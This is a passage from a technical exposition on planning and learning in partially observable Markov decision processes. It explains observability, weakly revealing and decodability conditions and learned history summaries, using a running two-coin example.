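These bounds also cover only one substitution, after which the agent follows a complete plan. A planner that approximates its belief at every step can make a new error each time. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) bound the total loss in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. If, under every policy, the approximate and true beliefs at each step differ by at most ε on average, measured as the sum of absolute differences between their entries, the resulting policy loses at most 2εH(H − 1).

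### Requiring different beliefs to look different

Golowich and colleagues look for POMDPs in which planning is easier than in the worst case. They assume that different beliefs always give noticeably different predictions, a condition that Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour introduced in 2007. Let O(o | s) be the probability that state s emits observation o, and write bO for the distribution of the observation when the state has distribution b. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step and for all beliefs b and b',

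‖bO − b'O‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b'‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. (This γ is not a discount factor.) The condition says nothing about how the hidden state moves. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage, because one can often install a better sensor but can rarely change the dynamics.

For the two coins, any difference between beliefs has the form (x, −x), with size 2|x|. The probability of one result differs by 0.51x − 0.49x = 0.02x and that of the other by −0.02x, so the difference in observation probabilities has size 0.04|x|. The ratio of the two sizes is 0.02, so the coins are γ-observable with γ = 0.02. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. The tiger problem is not γ-observable for any positive γ, because the report after opening a door carries no information. The three lasting coins are not either, because they have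 more hidden states than observations, although two tosses can separate any two beliefs about them.

In a γ-observable POMDP, an agent that starts with the wrong belief soon corrects it. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that in any POMDP, a Bayesian's predictions approach the correct ones even if the prior is wrong, as long as the prior does not rule out anything that can happen. But the predictions may converge slowly, and the beliefs about the hidden state may not approach the correct ones. Golowich and colleagues prove that under γ-observability, the average error of the belief shrinks exponentially fast.

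A planner can therefore forget everything except the last L actions and observations. It pretends that the agent's belief before that window was uniform, computes the belief at the end of the window, and plans with that. With S states, A actions, O observations and H steps, this finds a policy within ε of the best in time

H (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is a constant. A different analysis gives

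H (OA)^(C log(SH/ε) log(H log(S)/ε)/γ²).

Both are quasipolynomial for a fixed γ, since the exponent grows only like a power of a logarithm. For the two coins, however, 1/γ⁴ is 6.25 million and 1/γ² is 2,500. Because these numbers appear in the exponent, the theorem is informative for moderately good sensors but not for coins this similar.

Some dependence on 1/γ² is unavoidable in any argument based on forgetting. Golowich and colleagues prove this with two coins whose biases are 1/2 + g and 1/2 − g. Each toss gives about 8g² nats of evidence, so an agent with the wrong prior needs a number of tosses proportional to 1/g² to correct it.

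### What happens without the condition

Planning takes more than polynomial time even when γ is a constant, unless a standard conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The conjecture is that no algorithm can always decide in time 2^o(n) whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause of a 3SAT formula. Golowich and colleagues turn such a formula into a POMDP made of many trials. In each trial, a clause is drawn at random, and the agent sets the variables without being told the clause. The sensor reveals the clause with probability γ at each step. In a few trials it reveals nothing, so only an assignment that satisfies every clause can succeed in every trial.

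Planning can be hard even when any two single states are easy to tell apart. Golowich and colleagues represent each clause by two hidden states whose observations are very different from each other and from those of every other state. But an even mixture of the two states gives every observation the same probability, whichever clause it is. The agent therefore learns nothing about the clause, and planning is again as hard as satisfiability. Likewise, an even mixture of the two fixed single-use coins looks the same as a fair coin.

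Other work uses similar conditions for learning, where the agent does not know the probabilities in advance. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without assumptions about structure, the number of samples needed scales with the space of possible beliefs, which is exponentially large. In 2022, Liu and colleagues introduced the m-step α-weakly revealing condition, which requires the outcomes of m steps to separate the hidden states by a margin of α. In the terms used here, the vectors of tests of that length must span the whole space, and α measures how far they are from failing to span it.

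The two coins are 1-step weakly revealing with α = 0.02. The three lasting coins fail the 1-step condition but meet the 2-step one, so the weakly revealing condition covers cases that γ-observability excludes. When it holds, according to *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the number of samples needed to learn a nearly optimal policy is polynomial in S, A^m and H. The same paper proves that if an agent can choose to measure the hidden state and rewards depend only on the observed part of the state, the problem is always 2-step weakly revealing with α = 1, the best possible margin. The option to measure therefore makes learning tractable in these problems, even if the agent rarely uses it.

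### Guessing the state correctly some of the time

A newer condition asks for less than observability. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call a POMDP ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is correct with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. They find a policy within ε of the best in time

poly(input size) × (C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε)/ρ),

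where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants.

Their proof does not need the agent to forget its initial belief. Over a long enough window, the guessing rule is almost certain to be correct at least once. If the time of the last correct guess were known, the planner could start from the state guessed then and compute the current belief exactly, using only the actions and observations since. That time is unknown, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible time. These probabilities contain any older information that still matters, and the planner rounds them to a finite grid.

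Every γ-observable POMDP is decodable, with ρ at least a constant times γ², but some decodable POMDPs are not observable. Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear programme finds the best ρ in polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard in the worst case.

The best rule for the two coins is to guess the 0.51 coin after a 1 and the other after a 0, which is correct with probability 0.51 for either coin. So ρ = 0.51, which is far larger than γ = 0.02 but is little evidence that the coins are easy to tell apart, because guessing at random is correct with probability 1/S in any POMDP. Spaan's example has ρ = 1/2 even though its observations are worthless. The condition makes planning easier only when there are many hidden states and observations narrow them down to a few.

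| Condition | What it requires | Value for the two coins | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-observable | One observation separates all pairs of beliefs | 0.02 | Quasipolynomial planning for fixed γ |
| m-step weakly revealing | m steps separate all pairs of beliefs | 0.02 for m = 1 | Learning from polynomially many samples for fixed m |
| ρ-decodable | A guess from one observation is often correct | 0.51 | Quasipolynomial planning for fixed ρ |

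### Learning which histories to merge

When no one has written down the hidden states, an agent can learn a summary of its history directly, usually with a neural network. Let z be the summary that the network computes from history h. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, sort such summaries by what they predict:

- An observation-predictive summary predicts the expected reward and the distribution of the next observation, and the agent can update it from the last action and observation.
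- A self-predictive summary predicts the expected reward and the distribution of the next summary.
- A value-predictive summary predicts only the optimal value of each action.

Every summary of the first type (observation-predictive) is also of the second type (self-predictive), and every summary of the second type is also of the third. The reverse isn't always true. For example, if an agent's reward doesn't depend on the coin it is tossing, a self-predictive summary can ignore the tosses, but an observation-predictive one has to track the coin's bias. In terms of beliefs, the second type corresponds to bisimulation on the belief MDP with rewards but without observation labels.

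Predicting the next summary is not a sufficient goal by itself, because a network that gives every history the same summary does it perfectly. Ni and colleagues prove that training for value as well removes the need for a separate reward prediction. If the value Q(z, a) is exactly right and z predicts the next summary z', then the expected reward must be

Q(z, a) − γ E[max over a' of Q(z', a')],

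where γ is again the discount factor. Their algorithm therefore adds a single extra training objective to ordinary value learning. They also analyse a common technique that treats the next summary as a fixed target during each training step, and find that it can help prevent the collapse to a constant. They tested the algorithm on fully observable tasks, tasks with added distractions and POMDPs with sparse rewards, and report that the results supported their theoretical predictions.

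A trained network meets these conditions only approximately. Subramanian and colleagues (2022) call a summary that does so an approximate information state. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the summary predicts each expected reward to within ε, and its predicted distribution of the next summary is within total variation distance δ of the true one. Values in the summary model are then at most 1/(1 − γ), so the error in an action's value satisfies

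error ≤ ε + γδ/(1 − γ) + γ × error.

Solving this gives an error of at most [ε + γδ/(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ), and a policy that is optimal for the summary model loses at most twice that. With ε = δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the policy may lose up to 2 out of a largest possible total of 10. A strong guarantee therefore requires very accurate predictions, although the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, as with the coins.

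*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for learning the belief update. The method first learns a simplified model of the environment, using an approach based on bisimulation metrics, and then trains a network to reproduce that model's Bayes updates. The paper proves that the resulting beliefs are suitable for learning the optimal value, assuming that the agent can see the true state during training, as it can in a simulator. Because the simulator reveals the true state, this kind of training can teach an agent to track facts that no observation reflects, such as whether an unused coin is fair.
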